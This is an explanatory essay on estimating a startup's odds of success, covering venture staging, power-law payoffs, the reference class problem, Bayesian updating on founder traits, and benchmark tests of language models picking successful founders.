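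Investors would not need to fund ventures in stages if they could recognise the winners at the start. Kerr and colleagues compared the scores that partners at one successful venture firm gave companies when they first invested with the companies' eventual returns, and found a correlation of only 0.1. The firm had already rejected the companies it liked least, so its partners may be better at judging startups in general than this suggests. But they could hardly tell which of the companies they chose would do best. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, argue more generally that investors can learn what a new technology venture is worth only by funding it step by step.

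A high failure rate may therefore be a sign of good management. Kerr and colleagues write that some of the best venture firms have among the highest rates of abandoning projects. They also compared venture-backed companies that began between 1986 and 1997 with similar companies without venture money. By 2007, 75% of the venture-backed group had shut down, against 66% of the others. But the surviving venture-backed companies employed 3.6 times as many people as their whole group had at the start, while the other survivors employed two thirds as many as their own group had. Investors had picked companies with more potential, which probably explains part of the difference.

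In practice, stopping early may save less than the Saltmere example suggests. The European funds had put an average of €2.6 million into each company they wrote off, nearly four fifths of the €3.3 million average for those they sold at a profit.

Staging works best when an early test is cheap and informative. A software company can release a basic version of its product and see whether anyone uses it. A new way of producing renewable energy may need a full-sized plant before anyone knows whether it works, and Kerr and colleagues say that venture investors largely withdrew from such projects after learning this from experience. Simulation sometimes helps. Engineers at the nuclear company TerraPower, for example, can test a reactor design on a supercomputer before anyone pays for a plant. Staging also creates a risk, since a sound company can run out of money if it needs its next round when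 investors are nervous.

### The objection that a huge prize can excuse any bet

Venture investors often defend their failures by pointing to a few enormous successes. They call this pattern the Babe Ruth effect, after a baseball player famous for both strikeouts and home runs. It occurs in many kinds of investing but is especially pronounced in venture capital, according to *Performance Data and the Babe Ruth Effect in Venture Capital*, an article from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Chen gives some evidence for it in *Why startups are hard*, reporting that funds that return more than five times their capital lose money on about as many investments as funds that return two or three times, but have much bigger winners. That difference is partly a result of how the funds are grouped, because a fund with one gigantic winner will land in the top group whether its manager was skilled or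 lucky.

A sceptic can object that this reasoning would justify any project. If a project has one chance in a million of succeeding, its promoter need only claim that success would pay two million times the stake. The project would then satisfy the break-even rule, and it would take millions of failures to refute the claim.

The bet does pass the rule if both numbers are right. The promoter's mistake is to choose the prize and the odds separately, because in a power law with an alpha above 1, the odds shrink faster than the prize grows. With an alpha of 1.12, a prize ten times larger is 13 times rarer, so the prize multiplied by its odds falls by about a quarter. Naming a bigger prize therefore weakens the case for the bet unless there is separate evidence that this project is unusually likely to win it.

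The promoter must also show that the tail exists for the kind of project in question. The American exits are evidence about venture-backed American companies, but they are little guide to restaurants, and Prencipe's results suggest a thinner tail even for European startups. The comparison must also include everyone who tried. In *Timing Technology*, the writer Gwern gives the example of Pets.com, whose founders were right that Americans would buy pet food online. Its shares became worthless, while Chewy, a later company with much the same idea, was worth $37 billion in mid-2021. Someone who counted only Chewy would badly overestimate the average payoff from selling pet food online.

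Average returns directly test whether ventures are good bets, because they include the jackpots along with the failures. Gao and Schwartz (2026), in *Does VC Improve Portfolio Outcomes or Complicate Them?*, found that venture capital's long-run returns were broadly in line with those of other private investments. So the jackpots have been large enough to pay for the failures, but not large enough to make a startup picked at random an unusually good investment.

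The typical fund is a poor guide here because it may have missed the few investments with very large returns. Carta's *The Median VC Fund Should Not Be Expected to Beat the S&P* makes this point about comparisons with the stock market. Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance* reports that, among funds that started in 2017, the median was worth 1.89 times the money paid in, while the top tenth reached at least 4.08 times.

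Those multiples include estimated values for companies the funds have not yet sold, and these estimates can be too high. Of the 17 American startups valued at $1 billion or more that went public in 2025, 14 did so at a lower valuation than one private investors had previously given them, according to Stanford. In the third quarter of 2026, 992 such companies were still private, with a combined valuation of $5.7 trillion, and only 18 venture-backed companies of any size went public, according to the NVCA.

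Even a complete record of returns may not show whether a venture is a good bet if the claimed jackpot is rare enough. If one project in 1,000 pays off, 100 projects in a row will probably fail, and it would take about 3,000 straight failures to make the claimed odds implausible at the usual 5% level. Venture capital has records on that scale, but for a kind of project that people have tried only a dozen times, past returns can neither confirm the jackpot nor rule it out.

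## How the choice of comparison group changes the odds

Using the break-even rule requires an estimate of a startup's chance of success, which depends on the companies it is compared with. Suppose Saltmere has been through Y Combinator and then taken an early investment from a leading venture firm. Its chance of becoming an outlier success, based on counts by Chen and colleagues, is 1.9% when compared with American startups in general, 3.2% with Y Combinator companies and 5.6% with the early investments of leading venture firms.

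These gaps are large enough to reverse a decision about whether to invest in Saltmere. If we assume for simplicity that an investor would collect 30 times the stake from an outlier success and nothing otherwise, each dollar invested returns an average of 57 cents at a 1.9% chance of such a success, 96 cents at 3.2% and $1.68 at 5.6%.

### The reference class problem

The problem is hardest when a case belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome is more common in one than in the other. Saltmere belongs to two such classes, Y Combinator companies and companies backed by leading firms, and many companies in each class are not in the other. A forecaster can count the successes in each class but can't measure a success rate for Saltmere, because it will succeed or fail only once.

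It is hard to estimate the odds for companies that belong to both classes from the two rates alone. Those companies might do better than either class, because two sets of experts picked them. They might also do worse than other companies backed by a leading firm, if the strongest founders skip Y Combinator.

The English logician John Venn described the reference class problem in the nineteenth century. He imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis, and asked whether an Englishman with tuberculosis should go. The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named the problem.

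Philosophers have usually treated it as a flaw in frequentism, the theory that a probability is a frequency within some class. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that it troubles every account of probability that is informative enough to guide a decision:

- On the classical account, a probability is a share of equally possible cases, so someone has to decide how to divide up the possibilities.
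- On the logical account, it is the degree to which evidence supports a claim, and the answer varies with the evidence one includes.
- On the propensity account, it is the tendency of a set-up to produce a result. Saltmere's set-up could include its investors, its founders or the price of salmon.
- On the subjectivist account, it is a person's degree of belief. If beliefs only have to be consistent with one another, the problem disappears, but then a founder who gives Saltmere a 90% chance has made no mistake. If beliefs must also match known frequencies, the founder has to choose a class.

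Hájek thinks treating every probability as conditional removes part of the problem. Saltmere's chance is 3.2% given that Y Combinator backed it and 5.6% given that a leading firm did, and these statements don't contradict each other. But an investor who knows both facts still needs one number to act on, and Hájek concedes that this practical problem remains.

### Narrow classes fit better but hold fewer cases

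Reichenbach advised using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (Franklin, 2010) quotes this with approval but adds that only relevant features should narrow the class. Splitting startups by the first letter of their names would shrink the sample without improving the comparison.

Even with that correction, the two parts of the advice conflict, because each relevant feature used to define the class makes it more like Saltmere but leaves fewer companies in it. Seven yes-or-no features that each split the class in half would reduce 1,000 companies to about eight. The estimate's typical error grows with the square root of the reduction in sample size. If the true rate is 5.6%, the typical error is 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 companies, 2.3 points with 100 and 7.3 points with ten.

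Narrowing a reference class far enough leaves only the case being forecast. In *Multitudinous outside views*, Manheim (2020) tries to forecast how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un will live. North Korean men are a poor comparison, so he moves to dictators, then to dictators of small countries, and then to dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi died after giving up his nuclear programme, a class that contains only Kim.

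Suppose the records of leading venture firms include ten earlier companies that sold sensors to farms, and two of them became outlier successes. This is the closest comparison to Saltmere so far, and its base rate is 20%. But a 95% confidence interval for two successes in ten runs from about 2.5% to 56%, so the results are compatible with both the wider class's 5.6% and a rate ten times as high. If one of the two successes had failed, the base rate would have been 10%. Reichenbach's rule gives 20% if ten cases are enough for reliable statistics and 5.6% if they aren't, but it doesn't specify how many are enough.

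### Choosing the class with a formula

Courts run into the same problem, often with two lawyers who each have a motive to pick a favourable class. In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, the legal scholar Cheng (2009) points out that courts use statistics to help judge the rarity of a DNA profile, the value of damaged property or the risk that a defendant will offend again. In one case, a New York court had to estimate how much heroin Charles Shonubi had smuggled on seven undetected trips. It used the average amount found on other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport. Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge. Nobody proposed using the average for toll collectors, but it is surprisingly hard to state a general rule that excludes that comparison.

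Cheng's *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009) treats the choice of class as a choice between statistical models. Statisticians have formulas for deciding when a more complicated model is worth using. A common one is Akaike's information criterion, which gives each model the score 2*k* − 2 ln *L*. Here *k* is the number of quantities the model fits to the data, and *L* is the probability the fitted model assigns to the observed data. A lower score is better.

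Suppose the leading firms made 500 early investments, including the ten farm-sensor companies, and 28 of the 500 became outlier successes. One model gives all 500 companies the same rate, 5.6%. The other gives the ten sensor companies their own rate of 20% and the remaining 490 a rate of 5.3%. The extra rate improves the fit by 2.5 points but adds a penalty of 2 points, so the model with two rates scores slightly better. Under that model, Saltmere's chance is 20%.

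The Bayesian information criterion, a popular alternative, adds a penalty of ln *n* for each fitted quantity instead of 2, where *n* is the number of cases. With 500 companies the penalty is 6.2, so this criterion selects the simpler model, which uses the wide class, and Saltmere's chance is 5.6%. The choice of class, and therefore the estimate, now depends on the choice of penalty. Akaike's criterion would also have selected the wide class if one of the two successful sensor companies had failed.

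Cheng claims that such criteria eliminate the problem in court, where the two sides have usually proposed specific classes. Franklin accepts that the approach is workable, but notes that statisticians offer other, equally credible methods and still disagree about why any of them works. He prefers to first find which features correlate with the outcome, then use the class of cases that share all the relevant features. He thinks this largely solves the problem when that class is big enough.

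When too few cases, or none, belong to both comparison groups, the forecaster has the same problem as in Venn's example of the Englishman. Franklin's example is a Texan philosopher in a world where 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires, and nobody has data on Texan philosophers. He calls the problem unsolved. Thorn (2019) has since proposed a solution in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*. But Franklin also warns that any combined estimate would be unreliable, and this still seems right when the rates are as far apart as 99% and 1%.

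A formula also doesn't account for how someone found the class. According to *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, these criteria fail to prevent overfitting when people design their models after seeing the data, or consider many models without a good reason for each. Saltmere's founders could easily do this. If every group of startups had a true rate of 5.6%, a group of ten would still have about a 10% chance of containing at least two outlier successes. Founders who searched 20 separate groups of ten would expect to find about two such groups by luck, and could then present one of them as their natural comparison. The sensor companies are much better evidence if the founders chose them before looking up how they had done.

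### What changes with thousands of predictions

Aaron Roth and Alexander Tolbert argued in 2025 that the problem of choosing a comparison group shrinks for people who make many predictions, such as insurers and hospitals. Their argument concerns two models that fit the known data about equally well but often give different predictions.

Suppose a large investor has two such models for startups. The investor collects all the past companies that model A rated at least ten percentage points more likely to succeed than model B did, and counts how many succeeded. If A predicted 12% for this group on average and B predicted 2%, at least one of them must be wrong by five points or more, whatever the count is. The investor corrects that model for these companies, which reduces its average squared error, and looks for the next group on which the models disagree. Squared error can't fall below zero,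 so the process must stop, and by then the models rarely disagree by much.

In Roth and Tolbert's example, about 34,000 cases are enough to bring two models within five percentage points of each other on 95% of cases. That margin is useful for predicting hospital readmissions but far too coarse for outlier successes, because estimates of 1.9% and 5.6% would count as agreeing. Their formula implies that agreement within one point on 99% of startups would take roughly four million startups in the worst case, though fewer may be enough in practice. The 1.9% rate comes from only about 45,000 startups.

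Roth and Tolbert also say that their method does not solve the problem for an individual case. Saltmere's one result can't show whether 3.2% or 5.6% was the better forecast, and an investor with ten comparable companies has far too few to use it.

### Using several classes at once

Many forecasters use several reference classes rather than look for the single right one. *Model Combination and Adjustment* (Muehlhauser, 2013) recommends combining several and then adjusting the result. The class with the most data is often the least similar to the case at hand. *Combining Forecasts* gives the example of predicting whether a book will stay in the top three of a weekly ranking, where the closest class contains only two books, one of which stayed. It suggests scoring each class out of ten for both size and similarity, then taking a weighted average.

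For a narrow class inside a wider one, there is a more exact method. It treats the wider class's rate *p* as if it were the result of *m* earlier cases and adds the *n* cases in the narrow class, of which *s* succeeded:

estimated rate = (*m* × *p* + *s*) / (*m* + *n*)

This is called the beta-binomial rule because it uses a beta distribution to describe the initial uncertainty about the narrow class's true rate and a binomial distribution to describe the number of successes. It pulls an extreme result from a small sample toward the wider rate. For Saltmere, *p* is 5.6% and the narrow class has two successes in ten. Weighting the wider rate as 50 cases gives an estimate of (2.8 + 2)/60 = 8.0%, while weighting it as ten cases gives (0.56 + 2)/20 = 12.8%.

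| Wider class | Its rate | Estimate if that rate is worth 50 cases | Estimate if it is worth 10 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| American startups | 1.9% | 4.9% | 11.0% |
| Y Combinator companies | 3.2% | 6.0% | 11.6% |
| Early investments of leading firms | 5.6% | 8.0% | 12.8% |

The weight *m* reflects how much a forecaster believes true success rates vary from one narrow group to another. A weight of 50 corresponds to rates that typically differ from 5.6% by about three percentage points, and a weight of ten to rates that differ by about seven. An investor could estimate this spread from how much success rates have varied among other kinds of company. The rule therefore replaces part of the argument about classes with a measurable quantity, but people still have to choose the wider class and decide which companies count as similar to Saltmere.

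When neither class contains the other, or when the forecaster has only a list of rates, people usually pool the rates without considering sample size. The choice of pooling rule can then matter as much as the choice of classes. The plain average of 1.9% and 20% is 11%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The two rates are odds of 0.0194 and 0.25, and the square root of their product is 0.0696, which is a chance of 6.5%. To break even, an investor would need a payoff of about nine times the stake at 11%, and about 15 times at 6.5%.

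The plain average is correct if one of the two rates is right and the forecaster thinks both are equally likely to be. The geometric mean makes more sense if both are noisy estimates of the same probability, with errors that scale the odds up or down. Both rules give the same answer whether the 20% comes from two companies in ten or 200 in 1,000, which is a good reason to use shrinkage where the data allow it.

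The gap can be much larger with real data. In 2023, Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for the chance that AI with superhuman abilities would cause human extinction. One group of comparisons measures what share of other species died out after a much more capable species appeared. For the fifty-year risk, their weighted average was 6.69%, while the weighted geometric mean of the odds was 0.524%, about 13 times lower. (A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next smallest value.)

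The difference is so large because the individual estimates range from zero to 67%, and that range comes partly from the choice of class. About half of the species of very large animals disappeared after humans arrived, so the rate is 50% if humans are the only newly intelligent species counted. Freitas-Groff also tries counting all eight species of great ape, reasoning that the others are intelligent too and, as far as he knows, have not wiped anything out. That reduces the rate to 6.25%, and counting some 450 primate species reduces it to 0.11%.

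Reference classes of threats such as asteroids, supernovas and biological weapons widen the range further, with an average fifty-year risk of 0.005%. Across all of Freitas-Groff's groups of classes, the arithmetic mean is 3.75% and the geometric mean is 0.03%. Neither is a measured risk, and Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and offers the figures only as a starting point.

The plain average is easier to defend for someone deciding how much to spend on prevention, because one of the classes with a high rate might be the right one. If there is a one-in-ten chance that 67% is the right rate, the overall risk is 6.7% even if every other class gives zero.

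A forecaster who combines classes must also choose which ones to include. A reader of Manheim's post objected that the set of possible classes has no clear limit, and that the ones a forecaster thinks of depend on past experience. Manheim replied that forecasters need a model of what drives the outcome, not better weights. To forecast Tesla's share price, for instance, he would ignore classes of similar companies and use option prices, which reflect how far traders expect the shares to move.

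### Reference class tennis

When two people disagree about the future, each can often find a reference class that supports their side. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis" in a dispute with the economist Robin Hanson, who wanted to forecast the effects of new technology from classes of similar past events. In an example from *Inside/Outside View*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, one person compares the internet with the invention of agriculture and another compares it with television. If both insist on the outside view, forecasting only from their chosen class, they have no way to resolve the disagreement.

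Yudkowsky accepts the experiments that support the outside view but thinks they cover a narrow range of cases. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When asked about similar work in the past, they said they had usually finished one day before. Their past experience was a good guide because this year's essay is very much like last year's. Yudkowsky asks whether the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from one another. If it does, he calls the comparison an analogy and trusts it less. As a venture-backed startup, Saltmere is easily similar enough to past cases, but a technology unlike any before it may not be.

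In an online exchange, Yudkowsky and an opponent drew on different comparison groups. The opponent pointed out that people had repeatedly expected shortages of coal, food or oil to stop economic growth, while anyone who looked at other twenty-year periods since 1800 would have correctly predicted growth of 2% to 3% a year. Yudkowsky answered that a forecaster who trusted only precedent would have missed nuclear weapons, powered flight and the internet. The opponent replied that none of these had changed the growth trend. The two were partly forecasting different things, since a new invention can arrive without changing the growth rate. Agreeing first on which outcome to forecast would have resolved part of the dispute, but they would still have had to decide whether the next invention would resemble the earlier ones.

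Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but does not think it defeats the method. Some classes are more plausible than others, the range of rates is still useful, and comparing classes shows which one a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. In his own collection, the class based on what humans did to other animals gives the highest estimate of the risk from AI. Another defence is that participants in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments also had many classes to choose from, and the good forecasters still benefited from using them. The tournament questions usually concerned events a few years away at most, so this is weaker support for forecasts about technology decades ahead.

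### The dispute over the term "outside view"

In June 2021, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that people stop saying "outside view". He had heard it used for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and dismissing ideas because they sound strange. He estimated that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. His main complaint was that the other methods gained undeserved credibility from research that had tested only reference classes. He still favoured using reference classes, but wanted people to name their method, whether it was a reference class, an analogy, a trend or a guess.

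Yudkowsky agreed that people misused the term "outside view" but expected them to keep doing the same thing and call it "reference class forecasting". Kokotajlo thought that even this change would help, because listeners would be more likely to ask which class and why. Another reader had rarely seen the confusion and thought the word "the" did more harm, because it implies that there is only one outside view. Muehlhauser had already suggested in 2013 that people say "an outside view". A later reviewer found the distinction too useful to give up and recommended only that people consider saying something more specific. Kokotajlo called this milder proposal sensible but stood by his own.

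The evidence on both sides is mostly personal experience of conversations, so it can't show how often the term "outside view" misleads people. But Saltmere's case supports the request for detail. "The outside view is 5.6%" hides the fact that someone chose that figure from rates ranging from 1.9% to 20%. A sceptic can challenge the group, the outcome and the time limit if the claim is instead "5.6% of leading firms' early investments became outlier successes within eight years".

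## When a venture can claim better odds than its group

Saltmere's founders may well reply that none of these groups describes them. Most startups fail, they say, but ours is different. Their argument needs three premises:

1. The group's low success rate comes from features that Saltmere lacks, such as lazy founders or a product nobody wants.
2. Saltmere's founders can tell that it lacks them.
3. The founders of the companies that failed could not have said the same.

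Even if the first premise is true, it may change the odds very little. Suppose a flaw always ruins a startup, and a share *f* of startups have it. All the successes then come from the remaining startups, so a company without the flaw succeeds at a rate of *p*/(1 − *f*), where *p* is the rate for the whole group. If half of all funded startups have founders too lazy to succeed and Saltmere does not, its chance of becoming an outlier success rises from 1.9% to 3.8%. For that chance to reach 50%, about 96% of startups would need to have fatal flaws that Saltmere lacks.

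How easily the second premise can be checked depends on the flaw. The founders can easily find out whether fish farms have placed orders, but nobody can know yet whether a larger company will launch a cheaper sensor in three years. Founders also tend to overrate their own companies. Kerr and colleagues found that even professional investors could hardly tell which of the startups they had chosen would do best.

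The third premise is often the weakest, because almost every founder claims to work hard and understand the customers, including those about to fail.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change the odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is among successes than among failures. Suppose 95% of founders who later succeed say their startup is different, and so do 90% of those who later fail. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Saltmere starts with a 1.9% chance of success (odds of 0.0194), and its founders' claim raises that chance to 2.0%.

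Now suppose Saltmere's first customers renewed their orders, as they did at 60% of startups that became outliers and 10% of the rest. The likelihood ratio is 6, and Saltmere's chance rises to 10.4%. This evidence is much better because few failed companies had it. Books about successful founders usually leave out the failures, so they may show that most great founders were persistent but not how many failed founders were just as persistent.

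A forecaster who starts from the 5.6% rate for leading firms' investments should not raise a venture's odds because a leading firm invested in it, since that would count the same evidence twice. The founders' earlier careers may also justify little adjustment, because the firm probably considered them before investing.

### What a founder's record and age reveal

Founders who have succeeded before are more likely to succeed again. *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010) studied 8,753 founders of American venture-backed companies from 1986 to 2000. A company counted as a success if it had gone public or filed to do so by the end of 2007. Other things being equal, the chance of success was 30% for founders whose previous company had succeeded, 22% for those whose previous company had failed and 21% for first-time founders.

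The odds of success for founders with an earlier success were about 1.6 times those for first-time founders. *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital*, a summary by Lerner (2010), one of the economists, gives a success rate of 18% for first-time founders, which would raise the ratio to almost 2. That rate probably comes from an earlier draft, so the published figures are better to use.

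About a quarter of first-time ventures in this sample succeeded, so the rates themselves are no guide to Saltmere's chance of becoming an outlier. The factor of 1.6 may be more applicable, and it would raise a 1.9% chance to 3.0%.

Much of the advantage came from timing. Of the computer startups founded in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. The best predictor of how a founder's next company would do was how well other companies from the same industry and year as the founder's first had done. Founders who had picked a good industry and year tended to do so again, which suggests skill. But Gompers and colleagues also think a reputation for success attracts better employees, customers and investors. If so, even a lucky first success could make a second more likely.

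Older founders also tend to have better odds, despite the stories about successful college dropouts. Pierre Azoulay and three colleagues reported in 2020 that the founders of the fastest-growing one in 1,000 new American firms were 45 on average when they started. A 50-year-old founder was about 1.8 times as likely as a 30-year-old to build such a firm. Experience in the same industry also helped a great deal, so age may matter partly because older founders have more knowledge and contacts.

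### Do good investors pick winners or make them?

The rate is 3.2% for Y Combinator companies and 5.6% for leading firms' early investments, compared with 1.9% for funded startups in general. These differences correspond to likelihood ratios of about 1.7 and 3.1. The investors may have chosen better startups, or they may have helped the ones they chose do better. An outsider estimating Saltmere's odds can use the whole difference. Saltmere's founders should count only the help when they decide whether to accept an offer, because the offer itself doesn't make their company any better.

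Gompers and colleagues found that companies backed by top venture firms did better only if the founders were new or had failed before. Founders with an earlier success did equally well with lesser firms. This could mean that top firms are better at spotting good founders, an advantage they lose when everyone can see a past success. It could also mean that top firms give companies better help, which experienced founders may need less.

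In 2007 the economist Morten Sørensen tried to separate the effect of selection from that of investors' help, using a model of how investors and companies choose each other. Companies backed by experienced investors are more likely to go public, and he estimated that selection explained almost twice as much of that advantage as help did. If the same split applied to the gap between 1.9% and 5.6%, help would account for about 1.3 of the 3.7 percentage points.

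Accelerators sometimes allow a cleaner test, because applicants who barely got in differ little from those who barely missed. In 2018, Juanita González-Uribe and Michael Leatherbee compared these two groups at Start-Up Chile, a government-backed accelerator. Funding and office space alone had no detectable effect, but ventures that also received business schooling did significantly better.

People who have not yet applied to an accelerator can't claim its success rate. A commenter on the forum post *entrepreneurship etg might be better than 80k thought* accepted that founding a company might be worth an average of $4 million a year to someone already admitted to Y Combinator, but warned that this group is very different from people who simply quit a job to start a company. The top five companies also made up a quarter of the total valuation.

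### The VCBench experiment

Chen and colleagues built VCBench to test whether language models could identify future outlier successes by weighing together the many possible clues in founders' careers. Its 9,000 profiles list each founder's industry, education, previous jobs and earlier exits, and include only information from before the company began.

The researchers removed names, employers and dates from the profiles so that the models could not recognise famous founders. In tests on 300 successful founders, a model with web access identified 77% from the earlier profiles but only about 15% from the final ones. OpenAI's o3 model found 20.6% of the successes when the profiles kept more of the original details, compared with 7.0% from the anonymised profiles.

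Nine language models then predicted which founders would succeed. GPT-4o had the best combined score for precision and recall, with 29.1% of its picks succeeding (precision) and 16.2% of all successes among its picks (recall).

An investor could not expect 29.1% of GPT-4o's picks to succeed in practice, because the researchers had raised the share of successes in the dataset to 9% to make the results more stable. The likelihood ratio allows a correction:

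1. The dataset has 810 successes and 8,190 failures. GPT-4o picked 16.2% of the successes, or about 131 founders.
2. Those 131 were 29.1% of its picks, so it picked about 451 founders in total, of whom 320 failed.
3. It therefore picked 3.9% of the failures. The likelihood ratio is 16.2/3.9, or about 4.15.
4. At the real rate of 1.9%, the odds before the model's pick are 0.0194. Multiplying by 4.15 gives 0.080, which is a chance of 7.4%.

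The same calculation gives very different results for other models.

| Model | Precision in VCBench | Recall | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a pick succeeds at the real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% | 1.5 | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 4.15 | 7.4% |
| o3 | 42.4% | 7.0% | 7.4 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 11.7 | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 14.6 | 22.1% |

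The models with the highest precision picked very few founders. DeepSeek-V3 found only about 24 of the 810 successes, and its precision ranged from 42% to 83% across parts of the dataset, so 22% is a rough estimate. An investor who followed such a model would miss 97% of the successes. That could be expensive if the missed companies included the largest ones, and VCBench does not distinguish a $500 million company from a $50 billion one.

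GPT-4o's likelihood ratio is higher than the 3.1 for leading venture firms, but the comparison favours the models. A firm can invest only in companies that want its money, while the models could pick any founder. The models may also have had some hindsight even if they recognised none of the founders, because the training data of a model trained years after these companies began shows which industries did well.

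### Which traits matter in VCBench

Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, had GPT-5.2 write simple rules about founders, such as whether they had sold a company before, and measured the success rate of the founders who met each rule. Correcting for the real base rate gives these results:

| Trait | Share of founders who have it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of success at the real rate |
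|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier sale or listing | 3.2% | 3.8 | 6.9% |
| Founded a company that grew past 200 employees | 2.6% | 3.4 | 6.2% |
| Worked in venture capital or private equity | 3.5% | 2.7 | 5.0% |
| Attended a top-ten university | 11.9% | 2.5 | 4.6% |

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the traits are independent among successes and among failures. It would give a founder with an earlier exit, a company of more than 200 employees and a top-ten degree a combined ratio of about 32 and a 39% chance of success. But these traits clearly overlap, since a founder who sold a company may well have grown it past 200 employees first. Founders with both an earlier exit and experience on a board had a ratio of 4.9, not much above the 3.8 for an exit alone.

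Some of the most striking rules are based on very few founders. Security specialists who founded security companies succeeded 6.5 times as often as the average founder, but there were only about 17 of them. GPT-5.2 wrote 60 rules, so a few would probably look impressive by chance.

An earlier exit is good evidence that a founder has better odds, but few founders have one, and lacking one hardly lowers the odds. In *When Career Data Runs Out*, Ihlamur (2026) found that 84% of the successful founders in one sample had never sold or listed a company. Founders without an exit succeeded 8.5% of the time, barely less than the 9% average. Among them, the most useful career trait was experience in the startup's industry, which raised the success rate only 1.4-fold.

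Ihlamur concludes that there is little more to learn from career data, and that better forecasts would need facts about the idea, the team and the market. That is plausible, but the evidence for a fixed limit is weak, because the best entry on the public leaderboard had already reached a combined score of 36.6% with the same kind of data, compared with 28.1% for Ihlamur's model.

### Newer tests

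The nine models in the original experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The VCBench results published in the first half of 2026 are better, but not dramatically. Of the 224 founders that Ihlamur's model picked in the final test, 73 succeeded, which corresponds to an 8.7% chance of success at the real base rate. The rules that GPT-5.2 wrote had a precision of 37.5%, or 10.5% at the real base rate. That figure is probably too high, because Mahesh and colleagues selected and tested the rules on the same founders.

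The abstract of *Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM* (2026) does not make this correction. It reports a precision of 25.1% and describes this as roughly 13 times better than the average venture fund in the real world. The 13 seems to come from dividing 25.1% by 1.9%, but the 25.1% comes from a dataset with far more successes. The corrected chance is 6.2%, about three times the base rate.

*From Limited Data to Rare-event Prediction* (Kumar, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports a precision about ten times the base rate on a different set of founders, which would mean that more than 80% of the model's picks succeeded. The model also predicted how much money startups would raise to within 4%, which is hard to believe for companies so early. The paper doesn't describe limiting the data to what was known when each startup was founded, so the model may have used later information.

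Hindsight is also a problem in tests on real investments. In October 2026, Tang and Carson (2026), in *DealsFlow*, used GPT-6 Luna to score the original pitches of 142 British startups that a fund had backed at least three years earlier. Given a startup the fund had written off and one it had not, the system ranked them correctly 71% of the time. Ranking by the size of the fund's first investment, a rough sign of its confidence, was correct 51% of the time, close to chance.

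But the system could search the current web, where successful companies leave more traces, and the model's training data ran to May 2026. Tang and Carson acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the result comes from hindsight. They also show how easily a company's age can mislead. Across all 243 of the fund's investments, the year of investment alone separated write-offs from the rest 72% of the time, because none of the newest companies had failed yet.

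A test with stricter controls found much less. *DIALECTIC* (Bae, Malberg and colleagues, 2026) had language models debate the merits of 259 startups using only information from the time of the investment decision. A quarter of the startups went on to raise a Series A or later round. On the held-out half of the sample, the system's average precision was 24%, about what a random ranking would achieve. The system matched the human investors, who succeeded with two of their six investments, but six investments are far too few to measure the skill of either.

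The cleanest way to exclude hindsight is to forecast events that have not happened yet. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked models to rank 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put 79% of pairs in the right order. The best human forecaster, from a group that included 346 managers and three trained investors, managed about 60%. This is good evidence that models can judge what appeals to backers within weeks, but much weaker evidence that they can judge which companies will be worth $500 million after eight years.

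### The dispute over exceptional founders

Some people think the base rate barely applies to the right founder. The LessWrong post *Why don’t more rationalists start startups?* gave smart, hard-working founders at least an 80% to 90% chance of selling a company for $5 million to $10 million within ten years. Its writer reasoned that such people could come up with a good idea, build the product and sell it, and would probably avoid serious bad luck.

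Several readers answered that 90% of startups fail. If the starting chance of success is 10%, being smart and hard-working would need a likelihood ratio of 36 to justify an estimate of 80%, or 81 to justify 90%. Even if 90% of successful founders had both qualities, the 80% estimate would require that no more than 2.5% of failed founders had them, which is very hard to believe.

One reader counted 21 separate ways to fail in the post. If a startup has a 90% chance of avoiding each one, and they are independent, its chance of avoiding all of them is 0.9 to the power of 21, or 11%. A founder talented enough to eliminate five of them would still succeed only 19% of the time. To reach 81%, the startup would need a 99% chance of avoiding each of the 21. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate Kahneman's point that many small risks can together make a plan likely to fail.

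An average failure rate of 90% across a mixed group doesn't mean that its strongest members also fail 90% of the time, and the results of Gompers and colleagues suggest that they don't. Another reader therefore went too far in arguing that nobody should expect to do better because the 90% who fail include founders with rich parents, famous names and earlier successes.

In a third reply, a reader gave a better reason for hope, which is that founders can try more than once. Six independent attempts with a 10% chance each give a 47% chance of at least one success. The reader allowed two years per startup, but another thought five was more realistic, which would leave time for four attempts in twenty years and a 34% chance. The first of these readers also suggested that founders might improve with practice. However, first-time founders and those who had failed before succeeded at similar rates,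 21% and 22%, which suggests that founders learn less from failure than one might hope.

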